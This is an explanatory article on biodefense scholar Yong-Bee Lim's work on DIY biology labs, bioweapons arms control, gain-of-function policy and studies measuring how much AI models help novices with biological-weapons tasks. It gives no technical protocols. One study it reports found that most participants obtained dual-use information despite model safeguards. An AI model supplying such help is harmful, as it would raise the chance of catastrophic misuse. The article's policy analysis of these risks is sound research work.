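# Yong-Bee Lim on AI, biotechnology and the risk of biological weapons

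## Training in biodefense and research on amateur biology

Yong-Bee Lim is an American scholar of biodefense, the field concerned with preventing and responding to biological attacks and outbreaks. He has studied who can do biology, where they do it, and how likely they are to turn it into a weapon. He began with amateurs in shared neighborhood laboratories and later took up artificial intelligence (AI), which may give an untrained person some of the help that used to come only from an experienced colleague. How worrying that is depends on how hard laboratory work is for outsiders without AI, and Lim had studied those outsiders for several years before chatbots became common.

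Lim earned a bachelor's degree in psychology, then a master's and a doctorate in biodefense, all at George Mason University in Virginia. He worked there with Gregory Koblentz on topics ranging from Syrian chemical weapons to the spread of the gene-editing technique CRISPR through universities, according to *Yong-Bee Lim*, a biography from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Lim was a predoctoral intern at the laboratory, and had earlier interned at the federal health department in 2012 and 2013. He also held research positions at the National Defense University. He later became a deputy director at the Council on Strategic Risks, where he worked on arms control, and then joined the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organization. The FAS website now lists him as a former Associate Director on its Global Risk team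 and a visiting scholar at Arizona State University.

A few terms recur throughout this work. Biosecurity measures protect biological materials, equipment and knowledge from theft or deliberate misuse, while biosafety measures prevent accidents, such as a worker becoming infected or an organism escaping. Knowledge and tools are dual use when they can be used for both good and harm. The World Health Organization has a narrower category, dual use research of concern, for life sciences research "intended for benefit, but which might easily be misapplied to do harm", as quoted in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*.

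Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people gain through laboratory work and that written instructions never fully convey. Jefferson et al. (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, urged people who assess biological threats to separate the tasks that a robot could perform reliably from those that still need craft skill, and to consider teamwork, infrastructure and organization.

Lim's later work also covers two kinds of AI system: general-purpose large language models (LLMs), which answer questions and carry out tasks in text, and specialized biological design tools, which predict or design proteins, genetic sequences or other biological parts.

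### Amateur biology and the fear of it

Do-it-yourself (DIY) biology is biology done outside universities, companies and government. In *The Global “DIYbio” Community*, Kuiken (2020) dates the first official American meet-up to May 2008 and the first American community labs to December 2010. A community lab is a shared biology workspace open to local residents.

Estimates of the movement's size vary a lot, presumably because the sources count different things. Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* gives more than 50 spaces and nearly 30,000 people, including "followers", for the United States alone. *DIY biology a risk in the making*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an open database called DIYbiosphere that lists 64 community labs worldwide. *Short on time and big on ideas* reports data on eleven community labs and estimates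 that these made up half of all the organizations worldwide that fit its definition. These differences make it unclear how much of the movement Lim's study of nine labs covers.

Security specialists noticed the movement early. Equipment was getting cheaper and protocols were going online, and the worry was that some amateur would use both to make a pathogen. Brookings stressed that most DIY biologists had little or no formal training, which is a worry about accidents at least as much as about weapons. (The point is also in dispute: the forum essay cites surveys in which many members hold advanced degrees in the natural sciences.)

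In his early writing, Lim did not dismiss fears about amateur biology. In February 2017, the Pandora Report, George Mason's biodefense newsletter, summarized an article he had written after a conference on biological threats. He relayed the speakers' view that synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, has a dual-use problem. He also discussed what he called the "underknown" part of the field, where knowledge barriers were eroding, DIY practitioners were multiplying, and the consequences were unclear.

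Some of his colleagues already doubted the threat. The Center for Global Security Research, where Lim was an intern by early 2017, had held a workshop on community labs in August 2016. KQED's *If You’re Scared About DIY Bio Labs, Read This Story* (2016) reported that the participants thought self-regulation was working well so far, although an "unfortunate incident" would become more likely as the community grew. They called the lone biohacker brewing pathogens in a garage a "greatly exaggerated threat", because the scenario generally requires amateurs at home to do what professional biologists in well-equipped institutions cannot yet.

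That is a good argument, but it holds only as long as professionals cannot do the dangerous thing either, and it is little help in assessing cruder harms that are possible with existing techniques. It was also an argument about plausibility made in a meeting room, so someone still had to go and see what the amateurs were doing.

### The dissertation and the DEF CON talk

Lim went. He completed his dissertation, *For Liberty and Accessible Science for All* (2021), in December 2020 with Koblentz as chair, according to the Schar School's *Biodefense Dissertations by Graduation Date*. In it he breaks the security community's case against DIY biology into three assumptions:

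- The movement is likely to harbor people who mean harm, because its ideology is disruptive.
- Its members can carry out complex scientific projects now that they have access to the technology and the protocols.
- It heralds a world in which anyone, anywhere, can get hold of life sciences equipment and information.

Lim's complaint was that the existing literature offered little or no evidence for any of them.

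Splitting the case up like this is useful because most of the fear depends on the same person having intent, skill and access. Someone who wants to do harm but cannot keep a culture alive is not much of a biological threat, and neither is a gifted molecular biologist with no wish to hurt anyone. A critic of the narrative can therefore lower the estimated risk a good deal by showing that just one of the three is rare among the people in question.

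Between 2019 and 2020 he carried out a qualitative study of nine community labs across the United States. He observed seven of them in person as an active participant, but the COVID-19 pandemic kept him from visiting the other two. He also recorded Skype interviews with 43 lab members and leaders. He described why founders start these labs, why members join and stay, how the labs organize, lead and finance themselves, and how far they open the life sciences to the public. He then ran a threat assessment on the three assumptions, drawing on research on terrorism, the sociology of science and information technology.

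Lim concluded that the biorisk narrative contains "discrepancies" that need correcting, that biosecurity specialists and community labs should build closer ties, and that existing threat assessments need improvement. He advised policymakers to learn what the labs can and cannot do, so that they can reduce the labs' risks without losing their benefits.

In 2020 he took the same argument to a different audience at DEF CON, a convention for computer hackers with a side program on biology called the Biohacking Village. *DEF CON 28 Safe Mode Biohacking Village* (Handelman, 2020) lists the talk under Lim's name as "Understanding DIYBio and Community Labs". Biohacking Village also lists it as *You Know what They Say When You Assume*.

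In the abstract, Lim describes two common views of the movement. More conservative voices say that wider access to technology and knowledge can lead to harmful products, while more progressive ones answer that the community polices itself and fills gaps in science education, innovation and workforce training. Lim then reconstructs the framework that national security experts appear to use to assess emerging technologies, shows why DIY biology looks like a threat under it, and spends the rest of the talk on the "nuances" that complicate this "allegedly straightforward assessment". He accepts that the experts' alarm follows from their assumptions, but he disputes those assumptions.

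### What happens in a community lab

The broadest numbers on the movement come from a survey of 359 people, published in 2013 by the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington. More than 90 percent of them worked in group spaces, SynBioBeta's *Friendly, Open, Innovative* reported. According to KQED's account of the survey, most used harmless organisms of the kind found in a high school classroom, and many were still learning basic biology. The 90 percent figure probably overstates the share of amateur biologists who work in groups, because people who belong to a group are easier to find and more willing to answer than people who work alone.

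The projects KQED found in the San Francisco Bay Area were ambitious and benign. One group was trying to get baker's yeast to make milk protein for vegan cheese. Others wanted to develop cheaper insulin or a $30 alternative to the EpiPen, an allergy injector that sells for hundreds of dollars. Patrik D'haeseleer, a computational scientist at Livermore who helped run the Oakland lab Counter Culture Labs, said he could have an idea on a Saturday and start work on it by Monday, while at his day job that would take at least a year.

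Community labs do more than classroom exercises. The sixteen managers and members interviewed for *Short on time and big on ideas* described technically challenging projects, with high-end equipment and professional expertise available. Their difficulties were with timing, because living organisms can't be scheduled around volunteers' jobs, and cooperation suffers when nobody is free at the hour an experiment needs attention. The phrase "simple, supervised work" is therefore only partly accurate, since much of the work is simple but some is not. Supervision and the presence of other people seem to be more dependable features of these labs.

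Chappell, Quiroz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating a Popular Foundation for the Bio-Age*, propose a national network of thousands of local biology labs, modeled on the public libraries that spread literacy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They object that activity is now concentrated in Boston, San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and a few other biotechnology hubs. If the network were built, Lim's nine labs would be a sample of a much smaller and more self-selected movement than the one that followed.

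### How the labs police themselves

No government inspector routinely visits an American community lab, so most of the control is local. Lab directors keep track of what members buy, bring in and take out, KQED reported, which makes it harder to work on a secret project. The movement has also written some rules. The founders of DIYbio.org, its main website, say on the site's *Safety* page that they set it up before amateur biology became widespread, partly to establish good practice, as amateur radio operators and astronomers had done. In 2011, practitioners in Europe and the United States drafted codes of ethics, whose provision on safety was four words long. By October 2020, a group of them had published a 250-page biosafety handbook.

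All of it is voluntary. In the spring of 2020, for example, Just One Giant Lab, an online platform for volunteer COVID-19 projects, created a ten-member biosafety board, which published guidelines within weeks. Its members disagreed over whether they should be able to stop a project. Most preferred only to advise, some because they expected volunteers to reject mandatory oversight and some because they feared liability if an approved project hurt somebody. The platform's leaders later kept their distance from a group promoting a self-administered vaccine, and some of them credited the guidelines for that decision. But most of the platform's projects stalled long before safety rules could have mattered.

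Participants in the 2016 Livermore workshop considered a firmer option, a "soft" safety license for unaffiliated researchers, similar to the license for amateur radio. They also recommended that labs get to know their local fire department, health officials and police. Outright regulation may discourage amateur biology. According to the forum essay, British DIY biology peaked around 2016 and 2017 and has shrunk since, a decline that coincided with a series of notification requirements for people who modify organisms. This is a correlation in one country, and labs also close for lack of money.

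### The people nobody interviewed

The evidence on community labs favors Lim's side of the dispute. Lim, the Wilson Center's survey and the interview study *Short on time and big on ideas* independently give compatible descriptions of the labs as sociable places where people learn, tinker and struggle to finish projects.

The forum essay contains the best reply to this, and it starts from the same facts. If novices work next to trained professionals and attend hands-on workshops, they can pick up tacit knowledge in a community lab. A patient member could then overcome the barrier that reassured the skeptics, and the essay argues that AI is lowering it further. This seems correct as far as it goes, since the labs exist to teach. But skill with harmless organisms is far from the ability to make a weapon, and the essay concedes that the gap between a local incident and a pathogen capable of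 causing a pandemic "remains substantial". Novices in these labs also learn where other people can see what they are doing.

Lim's study is much weaker evidence about rare individuals. Even if his 43 interviewees had been a random sample of the whole movement and none had meant any harm, that would exclude, with 95 percent confidence, only a share of ill-intentioned members above roughly 7 percent. The fear has always been about one person in many thousands. The sample was also not random, because the interviewees came from labs that had agreed to let a biodefense researcher in, and they had agreed to be recorded. These limits are not flaws in a qualitative study, which can show how the labs work and what motivates the people in them, but they do mean that the dissertation is not proof that dangerous amateurs do not exist.

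Lim's research does not cover people who work alone at home, because he chose to study shared spaces. The forum essay cites an illegal home laboratory discovered in Las Vegas in 2026 as proof that a private person can overcome the legal, financial and practical obstacles to setting one up. The case shows that a lab can exist with no director checking the deliveries, though not that its owner could make a weapon there. The self-policing that Lim's subjects practice has no effect in such a lab. It may sometimes even increase the risk, since a community lab that turns away a worrying applicant protects itself but leaves that applicant to carry on unobserved.

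## Arms control and pathogen research at the Council on Strategic Risks

Lim's dissertation was about private individuals, but his work at the Council on Strategic Risks, a nonprofit institute for security policy, was largely about what governments might do with biology and how they could discourage each other from doing it. He served as a deputy director of two Council programs, according to his Federation of American Scientists biography. The Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons covers nuclear, chemical and biological arms, and the Converging Risks Lab covers dangers that span several fields.

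"Converging risks" are risks that make each other worse. The Council's mission statement, preserved on Longterm Wiki, describes systemic risks to security that "intersect and exacerbate one another". In a Council paper, *Navigating the Complex Intersections of Diverse Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bajema and Rezzonico (2021) traced the links between ecological disruption, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, for example. They argued that international institutions adapt badly to new risks in their own domain and are even less prepared for risks that span several. The idea is loose enough to cover almost anything, but it has a practical consequence for biology. An outbreak, a laboratory accident and an attack all call for much the same detection and medicine, so a government can prepare for all three without first deciding which is most likely.

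### A treaty without inspectors

The main legal barrier to state biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling such weapons, as NTI's *The Next 50 Years* (2025) explains. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had left countries free to develop and produce these weapons. The convention now has 189 member states, according to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*. Its first article covers microbes and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban includes organisms engineered with tools that didn't exist in 1972.

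The convention has no binding way to check that members comply. Vox's *Can a 50-year-old treaty still keep the world safe* (2023) gives several reasons, most of them related to dual use. A legitimate laboratory may keep anthrax to make a vaccine, and studying a virus takes much the same equipment as making it more dangerous. Germs also multiply, so a country doesn't need a large stockpile that an inspector could find. Compliance is easier to check for nerve agents, since a country has no innocent reason to hold a substance like VX.

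Politics also hindered verification. In 2001 the United States opposed a more formal mechanism, which sidelined the effort for about twenty years. The convention still relies on voluntary annual declarations, which nobody checks and some members don't submit. At the time of Vox's article, the convention's support unit had four employees, while the organization that enforces the chemical weapons treaty had about 500.

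The American objection had some merit. Kenneth Ward, the US representative to the convention, warned Vox that a verification regime could create "false confidence", since no one can check every biological facility every day. But the Soviet Union ran a large weapons program for decades after signing, which is a fairly strong argument for some form of verification. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) reports that members returned to the question in 2022 and set up a working group whose mandate includes "possible legally binding measures". By the end of 2024, the group was halfway through its work.

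### Is the taboo wearing out?

If nobody can verify compliance with the treaty, much depends on whether governments still regard these weapons as unacceptable. Lim wrote about this for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on threats from science and technology, where he had joined the first group of editorial fellows in 2021. *As bioweapons negotiators prepare to meet amid a pandemic* (Lim, 2022) opens with Alexander Litvinenko, the Russian defector who died in London in 2006 after drinking tea laced with radioactive polonium. Lim treats the killing as the first in a series of assassinations and chemical attacks in which governments grew more willing to use unconventional weapons. He also cites Russia's unsupported claims that the United States runs an illegal bioweapons program. He argues that norms against chemical weapons have already eroded and that those against biological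 weapons "may be next".

The word "may" is important here because Lim's examples are radiological and chemical. They show that some governments will break a related taboo, which is a reason to worry about the biological one, but they are not evidence that it has weakened. A year later, Vox reported that the taboo on states using biological weapons had largely held, although American intelligence believed that Russia and North Korea had active offensive programs.

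Lim also told Vox that biological weapons are the "poor man's atom bomb", an old phrase that refers to how cheap they can be. It is a less useful guide to whether anyone with an army would want one.

*Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an October 2025 article in which Glenn Cross and Seth Carus conclude that fears of a near-term biological arms race are overstated. States have struggled to find workable military uses for biological weapons, and any state associated with them suffers politically. New technology, including AI, may lower some barriers, but Cross and Carus think the biggest bottlenecks are still real-world testing and delivery. They would concentrate intelligence and defenses on a few "persistent problem actors" instead of preparing for a general arms race.

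This is a good corrective to the habit of treating every advance in biotechnology as an advance in weaponry, but it doesn't fully answer Lim's worry. Cross and Carus rely on two restraints, military drawbacks and political consequences, and the second depends on the norm that Lim thinks is weakening. If he is right, only the military drawbacks remain, and those could shrink for a country with unusual capabilities.

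Cross himself made that case about China in a June 2025 essay with Al Mauroni, which is also in the bibliography by Graham and colleagues. He argued that biotechnology and AI could give China more tailored options for a regional war, though open sources do not prove that it has an offensive program today. The two positions are compatible because one very capable problem actor can exist without an arms race.

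### Deterrence by making an attack pointless

The Council responded to the treaty's lack of inspectors by trying to make biological weapons not worth having. In August 2019 it held a workshop with Sandia National Laboratories on "making bioweapons obsolete". Christine Parthemore, the Council's chief executive and head of the Nolan Center, later made the case in an opinion article, *The US must separate nuclear deterrence from biological weapons* (2021), which called on the government to declare a sole purpose for its nuclear arsenal and to adopt "deterrence by denial" against biological threats. In January 2022 the Nolan Center released *A Handbook for Ending Catastrophic Biological Risks*, which the Pandora Report announced. Lim worked within this institutional position and should not be credited with inventing it.

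Suppose an attacker values a successful attack at V, believes it will succeed with probability p, and expects losses of C, including any punishment. The attack looks worthwhile if pV is greater than C. A threat of retaliation raises C, while denial lowers p by finding the disease early and treating or vaccinating people before it has the effect the attacker wanted.

According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's existing program aims to keep forces fighting after a biological attack, whereas denial would make preparedness so strong that adversaries would not bother developing such weapons. Denial first requires early warning, which means defenders must characterize a pathogen quickly and monitor its behavior in real time.

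That requirement is a long way from how disease reporting works. HSToday, covering a Council report on early warning, noted that many systems depend on reports that arrive weeks or more after a diagnosis, while patients may go on infecting others. Delay is expensive because outbreaks grow by multiplication. If cases double every five days, a health service that learns of an outbreak twenty days sooner faces one-sixteenth as many cases. (The doubling time here is only an illustration; real ones vary a great deal.)

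Denial through measures such as vaccines has a further advantage against a nuclear-armed state, because it doesn't rely on threats to retaliate. Mauroni and Cross point out that China's own nuclear arsenal makes American threats to retaliate for a biological attack less credible.

This reasoning has two weak points even when the attacker is a calculating government. The p in the formula is the attacker's own estimate, so a defense won't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it or doesn't believe in it. The defense may also fail. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* calls denial a cornerstone but insufficient by itself, because it is reactive and no detection system can guarantee early identification of a new agent. The institute proposes actively disrupting an adversary's ability to research, develop and deploy the weapons as well.

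Terrorists are a harder test because some gain from the attempt itself, through fear, attention or the satisfaction of having tried. If that gain is F, the condition becomes pV + F > C. When F alone exceeds C, the condition still holds even if p is reduced to zero. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and alarmed an entire country, so F can evidently be large.

The historical record also weakly supports this. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, whose 2022 study also appears in the bibliography by Graham and colleagues, found 33 biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries. At least 24 of the attacks therefore killed no one. Poor odds did not stop those attackers, but they may have stopped many others, who would not appear in a database of attacks.

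So deterrence by denial probably works best on governments and worst on the kind of people Lim's dissertation had examined fears about. Unlike a threat of retaliation, which is useless once it has failed to deter, early detection and a stock of medicines save lives even when they fail to prevent an attack. Against determined individuals, the better tools act before the attack and don't depend on changing anyone's mind. *Preventing Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, an article from West Point's counterterrorism center, recommends safeguarding legitimate research against exploitation and strengthening law enforcement and intelligence.

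### The gain-of-function debate

A defense that relies on vaccines and tests needs research on pathogens, and some of that research makes a pathogen more dangerous. *Parsing the Great Gain of Function Debate* (2023), which Lim wrote with the epidemiologist Saskia Popescu for the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier*, discusses how much of this research to allow. Lim signed it as a visiting scholar at Arizona State University, so it represents his and Popescu's view, not that of the Council on Strategic Risks.

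The House of Representatives had just voted to bar the federal health department from funding gain-of-function research on potential pandemic pathogens. Representative Thomas Massie, who supported the ban, wanted to be sure that such research did not produce "a blueprint for the next pandemic".

Lim and Popescu define gain-of-function research as work that adds traits to an organism to learn how it works. Most of it is unrelated to pandemics, and their examples include drought-tolerant crops and plastic-digesting microbes. The controversy is about a subset called gain-of-function research of concern, in which scientists modify pathogens in ways that may make them better able to infect or harm plants, animals or people. This research typically needs laboratories with stricter safety and security, and its results can spread online immediately to readers whose intentions are unknown.

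Proponents say that the research builds basic knowledge, helps forecast how pathogens may change in nature, and speeds up treatments. Skeptics reply that the knowledge isn't worth the risk, that societies can curb disease in other ways, such as education and changes in social practice, and that the experiments have never directly delivered the promised benefits. Lim and Popescu describe the two camps as talking past each other, and they oppose a ban.

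They argue mainly that a ban would have a chilling effect. They expect that within three to five years, cautious scientists would avoid even harmless gain-of-function work, and the United States would become worse at anticipating and treating outbreaks and less ready for new threats such as drug-resistant infections. They also warn that other countries might not adopt a ban and could attract the researchers and companies it had discouraged.

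The argument depends heavily on that chilling effect. Most of the benefits Lim and Popescu list come from gain-of-function research in the broad sense, while the skeptics object mainly to the dangerous subset. A ban on the subset would lead to a loss of drought-resistant crops only if scientists or funders could not tell the two apart, or would not risk trying. That is plausible if the legal definition is vague, but Lim and Popescu do not estimate how large the effect would be. They also do not name a vaccine or a warning that came out of the research of concern, which they would need to do to answer the skeptics' last objection.

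In the article, Lim and Popescu cite AI as a reason to continue the research. They argue that AI models need data, and that a freeze would leave gaps in what American models can learn, making them worse at predicting how viruses evolve and at finding treatments. Rival countries might then pull ahead. They do not discuss the obvious opposite risk, that a model trained on how pathogens become more dangerous might help someone make one. Others had already raised the general problem. The Vox article that quoted Lim on cheap weapons opened with a drug-discovery company whose software, when directed to look for toxic molecules, had proposed some 40,000 resembling chemical agents in six hours. These were computer designs, and for chemical rather than biological agents, but the company's chief executive was horrified.

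The recommendations hold up better than the forecast, and a reader who favors a ban could accept most of them:

- Oversight should cover all life sciences work, however it is funded. At the time, the federal requirements applied only to work that the government paid for.
- Laboratories should adopt the "just culture" approach from health care, in which staff report errors and near-misses without automatic punishment. Negligence remains punishable, but the aim is to find faults in the system.
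- Governments should test new forms of oversight before imposing them. Lim and Popescu suggest adapting "violet teaming", a proposal from AI development in which people probe a system for weaknesses while designing the fixes, so that pathogen researchers and security experts would work together throughout a project.

The first of these is slightly at odds with their fear of driving research abroad, since private companies can move too. They would presumably answer that supervision drives away fewer people than prohibition does.

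American policy has since moved toward prohibition. A 2024 policy set rules for overseeing risky pathogen research. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign entities in countries of concern or in places without adequate oversight, and ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 rules. The resulting White House Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research came out in July 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, it applies when researchers plan to create or modify an agent that came out of computer modeling and meets the definition of dangerous gain of function. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing models that could design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. American developers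 can therefore keep building the kind of AI that Lim and Popescu wanted to protect, though perhaps with less of the laboratory data they wanted it to have.

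## How AI could lower barriers to biological weapons: the 2025 account

In 2023 Lim and Popescu wrote about AI mainly as a reason to continue pathogen research. By 2025 Lim was at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and writing about AI as a possible source of biological risk. On June 12, 2025, FAS and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, brought more than 50 experts from universities, companies and government to a roundtable in Washington. Lim was the sole author of one of the three background papers, *Looking to the Future at the Bio x AI Risk Nexus*, which FAS published in January 2026 in its report *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*. The main body of that report summarizes the discussion, so its findings are the participants' and not necessarily Lim's. The institute also paid for the event, and experts who agree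 to discuss a risk are probably more likely than others to believe it exists.

### Lim's paper

Lim's paper is short and has no new data. He argues that the risk depends partly on how quickly the technology matures and partly on how experts and governments talk about it.

Lim thinks that the combination of several dual-use technologies could worsen the existing risk of biological weapons. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins with high accuracy. LLMs match or exceed PhD-level scientists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Cloud laboratories let scientists run some experiments remotely in automated facilities, and biofoundries let them test biological designs on a large scale.

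The virology test attracted the most attention. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. But the test only measured how well the model answered questions, and cloud laboratories may matter more in the long run because they could do the physical lab work in a person's place. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute raised this possibility in another of the background papers, and noted that some cloud laboratories, though not all, screen requests.

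Lim then describes how little experts agree. Some think artificial general intelligence will end humanity, while others welcome it. In biosecurity, some consider biological weapons inevitable, others see serious barriers to making them, and a third group combines the two views. His source for these three positions is a 2011 article by Koblentz, his dissertation chair. The meaning of "biosecurity" is also changing, because some communities now merge it with public health. One official who promises more biosecurity may therefore mean locks, while another means vaccines.

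The disagreement continues. A member of the National Academies committee that studied the subject wrote in The Connected Ideas Project, a newsletter, that the risks of AI in biology are "often overstated" compared with its limitations. By contrast, an AI safety expert in Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) expects a "'Mythos' moment" for biology, a reference to an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities in most software.

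Lim next describes four public stories about AI, taken from an earlier analysis of government and public debate: an arms race, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. He lists three more that present the life sciences as a growing existential danger, a green replacement for chemical manufacturing, or a major economic engine. This is the weakest part of the paper because he doesn't show that any of these stories changed a particular decision. It is still plausible that they do affect decisions. For example, a government that believes it is in a race will be reluctant to delay a model to test it for biological risks.

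Lim ends with three considerations for the future. One is that biology and AI are "value-neutral tools" whose effects depend on what people intend, although he adds that the tools themselves could act with intent if people lost control of AI. This is a large exception, because a system with its own aims is no longer a neutral tool. "Value-neutral" can also mislead in ordinary cases, because developers decide which uses are easy. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests poses less risk than one that answers them, even if both have the same knowledge.

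He also warns that hype about new technology is linked to cycles of feast and famine. Predictions about whether a technology favors attackers or defenders are speculative, so he wants steady work on disease surveillance and AI safety assessments regardless of the current mood. His point will apply when attention moves elsewhere, but for now money is arriving. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

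Finally, Lim says intent matters as much as capability. How useful this point is depends on how much capability AI actually adds, which was the main subject of the roundtable.

### Diffusion and amplification

The participants described two ways in which AI could raise the risk. The first is diffusion, in which general-purpose LLMs help more people with the knowledge, planning and troubleshooting that biological work requires, increasing the number who might be able to do harm. The second is amplification, in which biological design tools extend what people with existing expertise can design or attempt, increasing the harm that the most capable of them could do.

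The participants drew the distinction because the two problems need different remedies. Governance of weapons of mass destruction has mostly been designed for a small number of well-funded programs. Making chatbots refuse to help novices does little to stop a state laboratory that has its own software, while controls on specialized software would barely affect novices who rely on chatbots.

There is some evidence for amplification, but it is narrow. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Richard Moulange described an experiment in which scientists used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made a number of these viruses, and many were viable. Moulange called the work "a step change", although trained scientists did it in a professional laboratory. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reported that experts saw refinement in recent design tools but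 no fundamental shift. Biological models still had trouble with cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses.

Design tools also have few safeguards. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the assessment led by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), reports that only 3 percent of the 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguards. Of the highest-performing tools, 23 percent had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source.

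Many people fall between novices and state programs. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from LLMs than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The little public evidence about actual use fits this. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying research. These users were not the amateurs who dominate the public debate, although five cases noticed by one company are not a representative sample.

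### Why uplift is hard to measure

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Researchers often express it as a ratio. If 20 percent of people succeed at a task with AI and 10 percent without it, the uplift is twofold.

Getting that number takes time, and models change quickly. One participant at the roundtable pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. A finding of no uplift from such a study may have been correct for those models, but hardly anyone still used them.

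Biology adds its own difficulties because data are uneven, results vary with local conditions, and a plausible written answer may not work in the lab. People also switch between models and connect them to other software, so testing a single chatbot can miss what these tools can do together. The participants concluded that policymakers should avoid overconfidence in either direction, which is sensible but doesn't explain how they should act on a particular test result.

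Test results also depend on the baseline. In November 2026 the developer Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than another company's model, Kimi K3. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the study was small, had no laboratory component and did not produce a statistically significant result. Even a perfect study would have measured only how much Beam adds to the help Kimi K3 already provides. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total help available to novices keeps growing.

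Benchmarks are faster than trials, but Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide any information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to be most relevant to real risks.

### From attack plans to laboratory trials

The first well-known studies appeared in early 2024. The research organization RAND had 12 teams spend 80 hours each on plans for a biological attack, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. Experts found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with an LLM and plans made with the internet alone, but with only 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 found at most a "mild uplift" in accuracy and completeness, which was also not statistically significant.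 Both studies assessed plans rather than the ability to turn them into weapons.

In May 2025, a month before the roundtable, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4, citing "continued improvements" in the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. The company's trials had shown notable uplift, but trials of this kind had involved as few as eight to ten people. According to BISI, the major developers' testing in 2025 "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. That is a good reason for precaution, but it does not show that novices could now build weapons.

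Larger studies followed in February 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people without a biology background difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use LLMs, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The LLMs on their own often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

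The laboratory results were very different. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represented the steps of making a virus, using harmless substitutes.

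Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The largest apparent benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with LLMs and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that an LLM makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. LLM users still got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

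This trial is the best evidence on diffusion, but its headline result of "no significant difference" is weaker than it sounds. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is evidence against a very large effect when novices use mid-2025 models, but it can't settle whether there was a moderate one.

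Official testing in Britain produced more worrying results. In its first public *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, the government's AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write feasible procedures for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that the institute had tested this in a real laboratory. Because the figure is for writing procedures, it is closer to what Zhang and colleagues measured than to the completion rates in Massachusetts. The institute also cautions in its report that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

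### Does tacit knowledge still protect us?

An obvious explanation for the gap between the computer results and the laboratory results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, as skeptics had argued long before these trials. A chatbot can supply a written procedure, but it can't steady someone's hands or tell them that a culture looks wrong when they don't know what to photograph. On this view, AI models can keep scoring higher on benchmarks without making novices much more dangerous.

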